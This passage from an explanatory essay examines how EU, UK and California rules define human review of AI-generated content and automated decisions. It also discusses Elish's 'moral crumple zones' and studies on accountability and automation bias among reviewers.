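According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), the Commission's guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant expertise. The reviewer must at least check the facts; a spell-check or cursory approval isn't enough. If AI changes the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption from disclosure no longer applies. A company that breaks the disclosure rule can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines themselves are not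 binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

The guidelines include the example of a newspaper website that shows an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council decision. An editor who compared every claim in the summary with the article would meet the requirement to check facts, but could still miss that the summary left out the cost of the decision. The newspaper could then publish a misleading summary without an AI label.

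A publisher that claims the exemption will need some evidence of the review. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to having a review policy and a person with editorial responsibility, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The May 2026 draft guidelines also called for that person's identity and contact details to be easy to find, as McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* reports. The rule doesn't apply to private email replies, because they aren't published text.

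### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there have generally been able to make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

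Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". A company that wrongly counts a click as meaningful involvement may deny people the safeguards for automated decisions. The Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) apply the same definition to law enforcement, where a significant decision is one with an adverse effect.

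The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new test in March. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making) lists what the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
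- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, software flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning.

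Suppose a platform automatically suspends 2,500 accounts and moderators recheck 500 of them the next day. Under the draft guidance, the platform would have to treat all 2,500 decisions as automated, because no person was involved until after the suspensions took effect. The checks could still help the platform find its mistakes.

This is the clearest of the official definitions, and approving a suggestion with a quick click plainly fails to meet it. But the ICO doesn't require evidence that reviewers catch errors. A trained reviewer could consider all the right information, agree with a wrong suggestion and still meet every criterion. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the regulator is also preparing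 a statutory code of practice. In mid-November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, accepts human review of only some decisions. Its code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, recommends that certain services use *hash matching*, which compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Human moderators should review "an appropriate proportion" of the matches, depending on how accurate the technology is, and prioritise those more likely to be wrong. A service that follows the code counts as complying with the relevant legal duty. A service that chooses another method must record how that method meets the duty.

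A sample of cases can show Ofcom whether a detection system works, but it can't show the ICO whether a person took part in a particular decision outside that sample. A platform could therefore follow Ofcom's code and still make solely automated decisions about most of the accounts it closes. Ofcom also recommends that large and higher-risk services train their moderators and set targets for accuracy as well as speed. These targets should discourage moderators from clicking through cases carelessly, provided that somebody measures accuracy independently.

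### Patient messages and police reports in California

California's AB 3030 took effect in January 2025. If a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills, or messages that a licensed or certified healthcare provider has "read and reviewed".

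A doctor who sends a draft without reading it doesn't qualify for this exemption. But the law doesn't define "reviewed" or require any record of the review, and the clinic decides whether to include the disclaimer. An inspector or medical board might have only the activity log, which can rarely prove that a doctor read a draft.

The exemption also requires reading the draft but not catching its errors. In Biro's experiment, most physicians failed to deal with the faulty draft about the child with diabetic ketoacidosis. Those who read it and missed the problem would probably have met the Californian standard. The child's parent would then have received dangerous advice without a warning that AI had written it.

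A defender of the exemption could argue that a message a doctor has adopted is the doctor's own, and that a disclaimer on every edited draft would soon become meaningless to patients. This argument is reasonable when the doctor has thought about the patient's problem, but less so when the doctor has only checked that the reply reads well. The University of California San Diego's default statement avoided the choice between crediting the doctor and disclosing the AI by mentioning both the AI draft and the physician's review, provided that the review took place.

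California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written with AI to disclose that fact and identify the program, even if an officer has reviewed them. The officer must also sign a statement that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. An officer can sign with a quick click without reviewing the report, but the statement is then false.

The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings the software drew on. These records, which Draft One used to leave incomplete, now let an auditor estimate an officer's catch rate by comparing the recording, the draft and the signed report. The law doesn't require police agencies to calculate or publish that rate.

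### Elish's argument about blame

An officer's signature shows who vouched for a report, but the officer may not have been able to prevent an error in it. Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in a 2019 paper on "moral crumple zones", the people who take the blame when a technical system fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

In an automated system, designers, managers and suppliers determine most of what happens. The operator plays a small part and often takes over only when something goes wrong. But the operator is the easiest person to identify afterwards, and familiar ideas of responsibility focus on whoever was at the controls. As a result, the operator can be blamed for much more than they controlled.

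One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots misread the situation and stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Elish argued that accounts of pilot error gave too little weight to the system that had put the pilots in that position.

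In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators concluded that the driver would probably have avoided the crash by paying attention. They also criticised Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors did not charge the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

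This driver could have prevented the death, so they were not only a scapegoat. But Uber could have foreseen that a person watching a mostly reliable car for hours would lose concentration. Several people can be responsible for the same failure, so blaming the driver doesn't excuse Uber.

Someone who approves an AI summary may be held responsible for errors they had little time to find. A doctor can fairly be blamed for signing a note that describes an examination that never happened, but less so for missing an omission if the clinic had scheduled the next patient immediately afterwards. Social workers who take responsibility for AI-drafted records have the same problem when their employer counts on the time saved. The approval looks the same in the record whether or not the doctor or social worker had time to check.

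### Does responsibility make people check more carefully?

The opposing view is that somebody has to be responsible, and that people take more care when they know they are. If a hospital blamed only the software company for errors in its notes, its doctors would have less reason to read them. Naming one person also reduces the risk that two overseers will each leave the checking to the other, which Gaube and colleagues found in the hiring system.

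Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. They were less likely to miss a problem that the aid failed to report, and less likely to follow a wrong instruction.

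In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Professionals who already sign their work, such as doctors and police officers, may also gain little from another reminder that they are responsible.

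The kind of accountability matters too. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if that audience cares about how they reached the decision, not only about the result. People tend to agree with an audience whose opinion they know, and to defend a decision if they learn only afterwards that they must justify it.

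By these standards, a signature that nobody examines unless something goes wrong gives reviewers little incentive to check a draft. Random audits in which reviewers explain how they checked a draft should work better. Scoring moderators by how often they agree with an auditor could be harmful, because it rewards them for guessing the expected answer.

Fear of blame can also lead people to follow an AI's suggestion. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. A doctor who expects jurors to judge this way may be reluctant to override the software.

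The evidence therefore supports making reviewers accountable for errors they could reasonably have found, but it doesn't refute Elish. Accountability can give reviewers a motive to check, but their employer usually has to provide the information, time and authority. Article 22 puts the burden on the company, so Uber, rather than its fraud team, had to show that the team's review was real. SB 524 relies more on the officer's signature, but the draft it preserves can also help the officer by showing that a false sentence came from the AI and how many others the officer had corrected.
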